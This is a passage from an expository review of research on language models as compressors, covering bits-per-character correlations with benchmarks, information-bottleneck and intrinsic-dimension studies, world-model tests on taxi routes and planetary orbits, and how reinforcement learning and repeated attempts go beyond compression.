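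When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of simulations, but when k was 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70%. Neither learner represented classes, so the order in which the differences appeared didn't show whether a learner had learned an abstraction.

The two tests use different criteria, which explains the reversal. A learner passes the test for classes if verbs of the same class are closer to each other than to verbs of the other class, however small the distances are. It passes the test for individual verbs only if the average distance within a class exceeds a fixed threshold. A cautious learner keeps all its estimates close together, so it may pass the first test long before it passes the second.

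Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that transformers might behave like cautious learners because they combine individual observations with averages for a whole class. The comparison is imperfect because a class average requires information from other verbs, which the simulated learners never use. Those learners move their estimates towards equal probabilities instead. Houghton and Kapatsinski say that averaging over a class needn't involve a separate representation of it. They don't claim that GPT-2 is a pure memoriser, and they question whether item-specific and abstract knowledge can be separated at all in a network, since part of what a model learns about "give" is what it has in common with "sell".

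The simulated memorisers would fail Misra and Mahowald's test because they can't apply what they have counted for one item to another. But linguists and psychologists have proposed exemplar theories, in which people judge a new item by its similarity to stored examples. A learner of that kind might accept "a beautiful five days" because it resembles phrases such as "a few days", and would do worse if it had never seen them. Success on unseen cases therefore rules out a simple table of frequent strings, but not a memory that generalises by comparison. Houghton and colleagues found more direct evidence in hidden states, which contained both information shared by a whole grammatical class and information specific to a word's use in that class.

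## Do models that compress better also perform better?

The experiments on rare patterns each tested one ability. Other researchers compare whole models to see whether those that compress better also score higher on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They use "compression" to mean either text compression or lossy compression of the input, in which hidden states keep only what helps prediction.

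### Bits per character and test scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested 31 open models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. They collected recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on, including about 130 million characters of web pages and about 100 million each of Python code and mathematics papers. They compared each model's bits per character, which is much like bits per byte, with its scores on up to 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

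Models that used fewer bits per character had higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.93. A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. These figures cover at most the 19 general-purpose models, because the specialised coding and mathematics models took only the tests in their own field. Within each field, the correlation was about −0.95.

The models came from many organisations and differed in size, tokeniser and training data. Mixtral and Jamba also had unusual designs, yet their coding scores lay close to the same line. The relationship therefore isn't limited to one family of models in several sizes.

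How strongly compression correlates with performance depends on which text the models compress. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code, the correlation was much weaker. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. A model can therefore be better than another at compressing one kind of text without being better in general.

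Some of the agreement between compression and benchmark performance comes from how some benchmarks are scored. On MMLU, the researchers counted the option to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer. A model that gives high probabilities to accurate text will tend to do well on this test and also compress accurate text well. The result for coding is more informative, because the model has to write a working program.

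For mathematics, Huang and colleagues left out the three Qwen models, which scored above the line. Besides scoring high, these models gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens in two of the benchmarks, which suggests that their training data included some of the questions. The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored above the line for coding. The researchers suspected a similar cause but couldn't check it, and kept those models in.

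They describe the linear relationship as a "universal principle", which goes further than their evidence. They tested only base models, which haven't yet had the further training that turns them into chat assistants, and limited the context to 1,900 tokens. They also warn that the relationship may not hold for poorly trained models. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern in five models, but this adds little because each of its three tasks compared only two or three models, using scores from other papers.

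### A later test with newer coding models

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with more advanced models and found no clear correlation between compression and coding scores. They suspected that inaccurate scores were the reason. Some models could solve a problem but gave the answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. On one benchmark, the program could extract nothing from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers. Other models had probably been trained on similar questions and answers, which inflated their scores.

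The researchers therefore trained every model briefly on 4,995 examples in the benchmarks' format, a step they call format annealing. They chose examples from sources that were probably already in the models' training data, so that this step would teach little besides the format. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to one. The researchers also added tests of repairing, explaining and reasoning about code, and measured compression on 17 million characters from software projects created after the models' training data ended.

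With these changes, Xuyang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the average score. On a logarithmic curve, equal reductions in bits multiply the score by the same factor. If a reduction of 0.1 bits per character raised a score from 20% to 30%, another reduction of 0.1 would raise it to 45%, rather than the 40% a straight line would give. They explain the earlier result by noting that a short stretch of such a curve looks almost straight.

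The curve can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%. The researchers chose the logarithm after comparing both fits on the same models, so its advantage needs testing on other models. The fit was worse for individual tasks, especially code repair, and for the database language SQL. On one benchmark, some models produced long, meaningless continuations, and their scores barely followed the curve.

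Before format annealing, a model could compress code well and still score badly. Bits per character therefore seems to predict a base model's performance after a little training on the test format better than its performance before that training.

### What should a hidden state keep?

Bits per character shows how well a model predicts, but not which parts of the input it keeps in order to do so. To study this, researchers use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

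I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

Here X is the input and Z is the hidden state. H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the average code length needed to specify it, and H(Z | X) is the average code length for someone who already knows X. I(Y; Z) likewise measures how much Z reveals about Y, the text that comes next.

Suppose the input is "cat", "dog", "cats" or "dogs", each equally likely. The next token is always "sleeps" after a singular noun and "sleep" after a plural one. The model could keep different amounts of information:

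| What the hidden state keeps | I(X; Z) | I(Y; Z) | I(X; Z) − βI(Y; Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact token | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 − β |
| Only singular or plural | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the information bottleneck objective, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. The best hidden state has the lowest value, and β sets the weight on each bit of predictive information. When β is above 1, keeping only the noun's number is best. Keeping the exact token is never best in this example, because the second bit doesn't help predict the verb.

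In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks learn in two phases. First their hidden states gain information about the correct output, and then they lose irrelevant information about the input. The second phase was supposed to explain why networks perform well on new examples. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in 2017 in small networks trained on an artificial classification task.

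Two groups challenged the theory in 2019. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that the compression phase can depend on the network's activation function, and Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks don't necessarily need to compress to generalise. Finding both phases in a language model therefore wouldn't show that the compression phase improves its performance.

Compression is also hard to measure. If a network gives every input a slightly different hidden state, someone who could measure those states with perfect precision could always recover the input, so strictly speaking the network has lost no information. In practice, "compression" means that hidden states have moved too close together for the chosen method to distinguish them, so the result depends partly on the method.

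### Measuring the bottleneck in a language model

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, applied the theory to large language models with a method that is fast enough for billions of parameters:

- Scale every hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
- Pick 100 random directions. Divide each hidden state among them in shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for the directions closest to it.
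- Average the shares over all tokens in a sample of text and calculate the entropy of the result. It is highest when the hidden states are spread evenly over the 100 directions.
- Repeat the calculation using only the hidden states for one input token, such as "dog", and then for each of the other tokens. The average drop in entropy is the estimate of I(X; Z). Grouping the hidden states by what comes next gives I(Y; Z).

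Conklin and colleagues average the entropies over all layers. With 100 directions, the entropy can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Among the finished models, the highest estimate for the input token was 15% of this maximum, or about 1 bit. Identifying one token out of tens of thousands can take 10 bits or more, and Feucht and colleagues' probes could often identify a token from a hidden state in the early layers. The estimates therefore leave out some of the information in a hidden state, and Conklin and colleagues use them only for comparisons.

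Conklin and colleagues cite research suggesting that the length of a vector mostly reflects how frequent a word is. Because of the scaling step, their method ignores length, so it may miss part of what a model represents about frequency.

The researchers followed OLMo2 7B through training, using 10,000 samples of web text. In the first phase, information about the next token rose. In the second, which started when the training loss began to level off, information about the input token fell while information about the next token stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts. Ge and colleagues compared the development of features in Pythia to this pattern. In the OLMo2 study, the pattern also appeared with 50 directions instead of 100 and with two other collections of text. But when the researchers grouped hidden states by sequences of three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell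 in the second phase. They suggest that the text before and after a given point is too similar for a model to compress one without the other.

The version with 32 billion parameters followed a similar course, but the one with 1 billion fluctuated after the first phase and slowly moved away from the optimum. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, also failed to approach the optimum, despite training on 11 trillion tokens.

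The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters went through both phases, but the one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the 4 trillion used for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model needed more training and that the smaller one had less data to compress. If so, the threshold depends on the amount of training data and isn't always 7 billion parameters.

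### How close are models to the optimum?

Conklin and colleagues compare finished models by dividing I(Y; Z) by I(X; Z), a ratio they call optimality. In the example with cats and dogs, optimality is 0.5 if the model keeps the exact token and 1 if it keeps only whether the token is singular or plural.

The true upper limit on optimality is below 1. Suppose a singular noun made "sleeps" likely but not certain. A hidden state that kept only the noun's number would contain 1 bit about the input but less than 1 bit about the verb. Its optimality would be below 1 even though no other hidden state could predict the verb better. The researchers couldn't calculate the true limit for token lists much longer than 50,000 entries, so they used 1 instead. A low value can therefore mean either that a model keeps irrelevant information or that the text is hard to predict.

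Another difficulty is that the simple limit assumes all the information a hidden state carries about the next token comes from X. In these estimates, X covers at most four tokens because longer sequences are too rare in the sample, but the hidden state also depends on earlier text. The ratio could therefore exceed 1 in principle. Some of the four-token estimates did, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

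Across 47 models, optimality measured with single tokens had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks. The amount of information a model kept about the input token correlated negatively with its score (−0.38), while information about the next token had no clear relationship with the score on its own (0.08). In higher-scoring models, a larger share of the information was about the preceding few tokens. Optimality predicted scores for mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not for following precise instructions such as word limits (0.07).

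Bits per character predicted performance much more closely in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different models, benchmarks and types of correlation, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is large, and bits per character is easier to interpret because it needs no assumptions about hidden states.

The strongest correlation in *Learning Is Forgetting*, 0.76 across the same 47 models, is between benchmark scores and preference information, rather than compression. Conklin and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which raters had preferred, and estimated how much information a hidden state contains about whether it comes from the preferred or the rejected answer. Raters often prefer answers that are correct or relevant, and benchmarks reward the same qualities, so the correlation is not very surprising.

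### How many dimensions does text occupy?

A third group of studies uses geometry. Each point on a spiral drawn on paper has two coordinates, but its distance along the curve is enough to locate it, so the spiral's intrinsic dimension is 1. Hidden states with 4,096 numbers may likewise lie on a curved surface where far fewer numbers are enough to locate each one.

One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to compare each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. If the points are spread evenly in each small region, the ratio μ of the larger distance to the smaller follows

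P(ratio ≤ μ) = 1 − μ^(−D)

where D is the intrinsic dimension. Half of the points then have a ratio below 2^(1/D), which is 2 on a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions. In a high-dimensional space, the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first.

In *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) used a related method on three OPT models with widths from 1,024 to 4,096. They fed each model more than two dozen collections of text and took the hidden state of the last token in each passage. The intrinsic dimension of these states was mostly below 100. Text that a model predicted well tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.66.

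This result connects text compression to the shape of hidden states, but it compares texts within one model, so it doesn't show that a model with a lower intrinsic dimension is better. The researchers also trained the models further on some of the collections and found that text with a low intrinsic dimension was easier to adapt to, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.81. But they measured ease of adaptation by how well the model predicted the text during and after this training, so this finding partly repeats the first.

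Collections with more distinct tokens had a higher intrinsic dimension, with a correlation of 0.50 in the largest model. So did collections with a higher entropy of token frequencies, where a few common tokens dominate less, with a correlation of 0.44. These collections weren't generally harder to predict, so longer codes alone don't explain the correlations.

The choice of method matters here too. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni tried 12 estimators, and three gave no sensible results. The estimators based on neighbouring points predicted code length best, while principal component analysis, which fits flat rather than curved surfaces, was among the worst.

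### Middle layers expand first

The intrinsic dimension also changes from layer to layer. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured it in five models, each with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. In four of them, it began rising around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, at layers 17 to 23. Untrained models had no peak.

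At the peak, passages with similar hidden states no longer resembled each other in the way they had at the first layer. Probes for grammar and meaning also began to work fairly well around this point. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues conclude that these layers build an abstract representation of the text. They found that models whose expansion started earlier predicted text better, but five models are few for such a comparison, especially when one peaks much later than the rest.

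Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the idea that better models keep less of their input, because a hidden state can lose details of the current token while gaining information about the passage as a whole. Conklin and colleagues' better models showed this on a small scale, with less information about the current token and more about the few before it.

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found that scrambling the order of tokens raised the intrinsic dimension, whereas Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that it lowered the peak. Both studies included the same OPT model, but they used different estimators. The earlier study scrambled tokens within each passage, while the later one shuffled them across a whole collection and used passages of only 20 words. Any of these differences could be responsible, so anyone claiming that language structure raises or lowers the dimension of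 hidden states should specify the method.

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) studied how the dimension of a model's hidden states depends on its size. In Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension stayed around ten, but the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the model's width. A wider model thus spreads its hidden states over more directions without giving them more ways to vary locally. A lower intrinsic dimension therefore can't explain why larger Pythia models generally perform better.

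Lee and colleagues also found that the intrinsic dimension changed abruptly around step 1,000 of training, when scores on language tasks began to rise. At about the same step, Belrose and colleagues found changes in simple word statistics, and Ge and colleagues found changes in features. All of these results come from Pythia, so the shared timing may reflect how its developers trained it.

### Size, data and further training

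Larger models usually compress text better and perform better, so size could produce a correlation between the two. *Information Capacity* (2025) measures compression relative to the computation a model needs and finds similar values for models of different sizes in the same series. Much of the improvement in compression within a series therefore comes with extra computation, which makes it hard to tell whether compression predicts anything that size doesn't.

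Comparing different series helps separate the effect of compression from that of size, because models of the same size can differ in how well they compress. Huang and colleagues' line covers many series, and Conklin and colleagues also calculated their correlations with the number of parameters held constant. But neither approach controls for training data. A developer who collects more and better text will probably get a model that both compresses new text better and answers more questions correctly. Training on material close to a benchmark can also raise the score without a matching improvement in general compression, as the Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder results illustrate.

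A chat model may be more useful than its base model even if it compresses ordinary web pages less well. Chat training adapts a model to questions and answers, so the model no longer predicts arbitrary text in the same way. Huang and colleagues excluded chat models for this reason.

Conklin and colleagues found that further training raised preference information in the Llama models and in Gemma 3 but hardly changed how much information the hidden states contained about the input. Earlier Gemma models showed no consistent change in preference information. If further training also raises benchmark scores, it could explain part of the 0.76 correlation. Preference information also predicted how well models followed precise instructions, with a correlation of 0.39, but closeness to optimal compression did not.

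## Does compression alone explain what language models can do?

In this section, "compression" means text compression, except where a writer uses the word differently. Someone who says a language model only compresses text may mean that training minimises code length, that a short code requires the model to find the structure behind the text, or that the model has only stored patterns to work with. One can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

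### A blurry copy of the web

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compares language models to a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with three rooms labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three labels read 14.13. To save space, the machine stored one image for regions that looked alike and reused it. This lossy compression produced a copy that was legible but wrong.

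Chiang thinks ChatGPT's false statements arise in the same way. In his account, the model keeps statistical regularities of the web instead of its exact words, then fills the gaps with plausible text. An algorithm that compressed the web to 1% of its size would have to make up much of the text it reconstructed.

Chiang also explained why a compressor might understand something. The best way to shrink a file with a million worked sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator, which could then do sums that weren't in the file. He doubted that language models do this. GPT-3 nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only 10% of sums with five-digit numbers right, and its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1. Most of the sums it got right don't appear on the web, so he didn't think it had simply memorised them either. GPT-3's results show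 that a model can become good at predicting examples of a procedure without having learned the procedure, though GPT-3 dates from 2020 and its arithmetic is no guide to current systems.

Chiang describes the model as a compressed, damaged copy of its training text. This differs from text compression, which loses nothing. He notes that ChatGPT couldn't enter the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, partly because it doesn't reproduce the original exactly. That is true of a chatbot's replies, but the same kind of model does reproduce a text exactly when used with arithmetic coding.

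### Why a good compressor might find structure

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, put more faith in compression in a 2023 talk, which *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* reproduces in a machine-made transcript. He began by pointing out that when a model learns from labelled examples and has few enough adjustable parts for the amount of data, statistical theory guarantees that a low error on those examples carries over to new ones from the same source. Training on raw text has no such guarantee, because engineers optimise the prediction of text but care about something else, such as correct answers to questions.

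His solution uses two files. X is the raw text, and Y contains examples of the task that people care about. A good compressor that receives both files together will use patterns in X to shorten Y:

shared structure = C(X) + C(Y) − C(X and Y together)

C stands for compressed size. If each file takes 100 megabytes by itself and the two take 170 together, the compressor has saved 30 megabytes by using structure they share. If Y is English in a cipher that replaces each letter with another, a good enough compressor could store the table of replacements and reuse all the patterns it had found in English.

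The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. The length of this program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Another compressor can beat the ideal one by at most the length of that other compressor's code, because the shortest program could include it. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general. Sutskever proposes that neural networks approximate the ideal compressor, since a network with many layers is a small computer and training searches through the programs it can run. If so, larger networks should miss less of the shared structure.

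As evidence, he cited a 2020 model that predicted images one pixel at a time. As its predictions improved, a simple classifier using its hidden states got better at recognising objects. The method reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, but didn't quite match the best methods of its kind on the larger ImageNet.

Sutskever conceded that one can explain how GPT models behave without his theory, by saying that they learn which text tends to follow which. He also conceded that the theory doesn't explain why features so often correspond to directions in the hidden states. Another limitation is that the mathematics concerns the shortest program, which the network found by gradient descent only approximates.

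### Compression as a way to form representations

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a model could be a compressor in Chiang's sense and still represent things in the way that minds do. The rival he wants to exclude is a look-up table, a list that pairs each input with an output. In his account, an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

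- R carries information about z, so that the mutual information I(R; z) is above zero.
- The system can use this information.
- Using it allows the system to behave robustly in matters that involve z.
- R plays a causal part in that behaviour.

He offers these as sufficient conditions and leaves open whether they are all necessary. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets to someone who navigates by it, but not the ink, because nothing the person does depends on what ink the factory had. A successful probe of a language model's hidden states satisfies the first condition and may support the second. To establish the other two, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe how the model behaves.

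Yetman describes compression as one way a model might form such states. A model that can't store every sentence may predict better if it keeps a compact stand-in for what the sentences have in common. This answers the objection to representations based on Chiang's comparison, but it doesn't show that compression always produces them.

Yetman goes too far in claiming that a system which minimises its prediction loss thereby achieves the minimum description length. Description length includes the bits needed to describe the model, which prediction loss leaves out. Pretraining (the initial training on raw text) therefore doesn't directly reward a compact rule over a large collection of special cases that predicts equally well.

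### What a short code leaves open

Pretraining minimises code length by definition, but this determines only which predictions a model should make on text like its training text. Several mechanisms can make the same predictions on such text and different predictions on other text, and a sequence that never occurs in training adds nothing to the loss.

Hong Liu and colleagues showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) that models with the same pre-training loss can perform differently on later tasks. They used simplified, artificial text so that they could train several models to the lowest possible loss. Training for longer after the loss had stopped falling, making the model larger or changing the training algorithm could each improve later performance without lowering the loss. Models tended to perform better when small changes to their weights raised the loss less, a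 property called flatness. The training procedure can therefore favour one solution over another even when both compress the text equally well.

The close correlation between compression and benchmark scores therefore can't explain the differences among models that compress equally well.

### How good does a compressor have to be?

The file compressor gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy and gives common symbols shorter codes, so it can shrink text without using any rules of grammar. It finds almost no shared structure between large files, because it searches only about the last 32 kilobytes for a match. If an English encyclopaedia and a French one were joined end to end and compressed, the result would be nearly as large as the two compressed separately.

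Even a nearly perfect compressor can miss the structure, so it would not be enough for Sutskever to reply that gzip is a poor compressor and his claim is about good ones. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a predictor that ignores the board and always gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes legal predictions in more than 99% of positions.

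The ignorant predictor would also compress the game very well. Suppose the players choose at random among the columns with room left. Until the first column fills up, which happens after about 96% of the moves, no predictor can do better than giving each column a probability of 1/7. By a rough calculation, the ignorant predictor's code for a whole game is only about 1% longer than that of a predictor that keeps track of every disc.

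Vafa and colleagues also prove a result that favours Sutskever. A model that identifies exactly which tokens can legally come next after every possible sequence must have recovered the rules of the whole system. But a model can come very close to perfect accuracy without recovering those rules.

### Directions without a map

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training text named the origin and destination, then listed the direction of every move. One set of texts contained the shortest routes. Another contained the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks.

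The models did extremely well on two common tests. Their top prediction was almost always a legal turn, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their hidden states. The researchers then added two tests of their own. The first uses two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a proper map should allow the same continuations after both. The paper calls this sequence compression, and it is close to lossy compression of the input, since the model should discard the route and keep only the current location. The second test uses routes that lead to different places, and the model should distinguish continuations that are possible from one place but not the other.

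| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Treats same state alike | Tells states apart: precision | Tells states apart: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Precision is the share of the model's predicted differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it predicts.

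The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To check whether a few errors could produce such a map, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

A faulty map matters when something unexpected happens. Vafa and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of being replaced by a different legal move, as if the driver had met a detour. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes average about 40 tokens, so roughly two thirds of routes would have had no detour. The model therefore seems to have failed on nearly every route with a detour. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when each move had a 75%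 chance of being replaced.

The difference comes from the training text. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so training never penalised the first model for being unable to recover from one. Random walks often contain wrong turns. They are also harder to predict, so the model trained on them, which had the better map, almost certainly needed more bits per turn. The two models compressed different texts, so comparing their bits per turn directly is meaningless, but a low number of bits doesn't guarantee a good map.

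Large language models had a similar weakness on a puzzle about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined who sat where. Two different sets of clues can also leave the same arrangements possible, and a model should then accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 mostly failed to do this, scoring 0.21 out of 1. The best of the eight models tested, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. All eight are now old, so their scores may not apply to current models.

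### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of their suns and planets. The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in position in systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it further on a few examples of a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. If what the model had learned was already organised around Newton's laws, those few examples should have been enough.

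Its predicted forces were poor. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity implied by the predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

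The general method, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, works for any system whose states are known. They train a model briefly on random labels that depend only on the state, then see how it labels new inputs. A model that thinks in terms of those states should give two inputs in the same state the same label. (A probe in the usual sense reads hidden states instead.)

They used it on a simple world in which a marker moves left, right or not at all along a line of five positions. All five network designs they tested made legal top predictions 100% of the time, but their scores for treating equal states alike ranged from 0.48 for the transformer to 0.78 for an LSTM, an older recurrent design. This comparison resembles the earlier equal-loss experiments, but the researchers matched neither the losses nor the designs, so the result is suggestive rather than a strict test.

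Pretraining on 20 million Othello games didn't help the transformer treat identical boards alike. It scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for a transformer that began the new tasks with random weights. When the researchers trained pretrained models to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real board. The models seemed to group boards by their legal next moves, which is all that next-token prediction requires.

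### How damaging are these results?

A defender of compression can reply that the orbit model did find real structure, namely Kepler's. An orbit's shape is enough to predict a planet's next position, so knowing the forces wouldn't have shortened the code much. This is a good reply, but it weakens the original claim, because it means compression favors only the structure that helps predict the given text, which may not be the structure people hoped the model would find.

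The comparison with Newton's law may also be too demanding. A planet's own mass, m₂, has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so positions alone reveal little about it. Even Newton couldn't have calculated the force from positions alone, whereas the comparison model received the masses directly. But the lack of mass data doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out the distance between the bodies, which the positions do reveal.

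Yetman's account suggests instead that failing at a task doesn't prove a system lacks a representation, since even a driver with a good map can fail to get home if the roads are blocked. Further training may also have been too brief or too poorly designed to use what the model already represented. A representation doesn't have to be fully accurate either. A map that shows only the motorways correctly is still a map, and the taxi models could be using something like it.

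These replies weaken the evidence against representations in general, but not the evidence against a single coherent model of the domain. The researchers think the orbit model relies on rules that work only for particular tasks. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from this failure and describes its cause as unclear. Vafa and colleagues mention that Lemos and colleagues had earlier recovered the law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, after building Newton's laws of motion into its design. The data evidently contain enough information, but prediction alone didn't lead the transformer to use it.

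### Is it all stored patterns?

Yetman quotes an influential 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues that calls a language model a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". If this means that models retrieve stored strings, they should fail on problems whose answers they have never seen.

The taxi routes are a good test because Vafa and colleagues controlled all the training text. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test sets. The shortest-route model trained on 2.9 million routes, which covered at most 14% of the about 21 million possible pairs. For new pairs, it still produced the true shortest route 97% of the time.

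An old route may contain the answer to a new problem, because every shortest route from A to B also contains the shortest route to B from each intersection along the way. But the text doesn't name the intersections between the origin and destination. To reuse part of a route, the model would have to work out from a list of directions where that part began, which a store of strings can't do.

Yetman relies on two older experiments. In one, researchers removed a quarter of the possible games of Othello from a model's training data, and the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. In the other, a GPT model saw 60 examples that matched colour names to numerical codes, then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. When the researchers rotated all the codes, which kept the relations between colours but made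 each pairing unfamiliar, the figure was 36%. It was 13% when they shuffled the pairings randomly. Transformers trained without a rare English construction can also judge it better than chance.

The claim can still be defended if "stored patterns" includes patterns at any level of abstraction. A translator that had never seen "kitty" might choose the French for "kitten" because the two words share pairs of letters. Defenders call this approximate retrieval. Yetman replies that a system that sorts inputs by shared properties already uses representations of those properties. If the term is this broad, the claim is compatible with models having general knowledge and only describes one way of having it.

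The taxi model found routes that it couldn't have copied, but it failed after a single detour. This suggests it had learned something more general than a list of routes but much less general than a map.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Most current models receive further training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or a human rater scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A common version maximises

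average reward − β × (distance from the pretrained model)

The distance measures how much the probabilities have changed, and β sets how heavily the change counts. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose 90% of the answers to some question on the web repeat a common misconception and 10% give the correct answer. A perfectly trained predictor gives the two answers those probabilities. If the correct answer then earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, with β = 0.25, the correct answer's weight rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and its probability becomes 86%.

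This makes the model a worse compressor of the web. The average code length for the web's answers rises from 0.47 bits to 2.56 bits, but the model is right far more often. Reinforcement learning optimises something other than text compression, and the two objectives can conflict.

Every probability distribution gives the shortest possible average code for text drawn from itself. Even a program that typed random letters would be the ideal compressor of its own output. A defender of the compression claim could therefore say, correctly, that the new model compresses a different text, the collection of answers that score well. But if the defender can choose the text afterwards, no ability could ever count as evidence against the claim. The claim has content only if someone fixes the text in advance, as researchers do when they measure bits per character on new web pages.

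The formula does show how much reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. It multiplies the pretrained model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer that the pretrained model could never produce still has probability zero.

Chiang wrote that his analogy would stop applying once models produced text as good as the text they learned from, and he suggested judging this by whether companies used such text to train new models. Reinforcement learning partly meets this test. It trains a model on text the model has written, and the score adds information that the original text may not contain, such as whether a program runs. Scoring also checks each output, though only as well as the scorer can judge it, whereas a photocopy of a photocopy gets worse because nobody compares it with anything.

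### More computation for each answer

A model can also become more accurate without any change to its weights. Suppose it solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a reliable program can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^k

With 20 attempts, this rises from 10% to 88%. Compression can't explain the increase, because the model stores the same information about its training text after the first attempt as after the twentieth.

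A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and a long multiplication may need more. If the model writes out partial results, it can read them back and continue from there, as OpenAI's o1 does.

Code length doesn't measure how much computation a prediction takes. The product of two large numbers follows entirely from the numbers, so an ideal predictor that has seen the question would need zero bits to encode the answer, though a real one may need many steps to compute it. The theory of shortest programs also leaves out running time. A short program could play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation, and it would compress a collection of perfect games extremely well, but it could not choose its first move in any practical amount of time.

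Pretraining shaped the predictor that writes each step, but it can't explain why the same predictor performs differently when it has an hour to answer instead of a second.

### Features and the meaning of words

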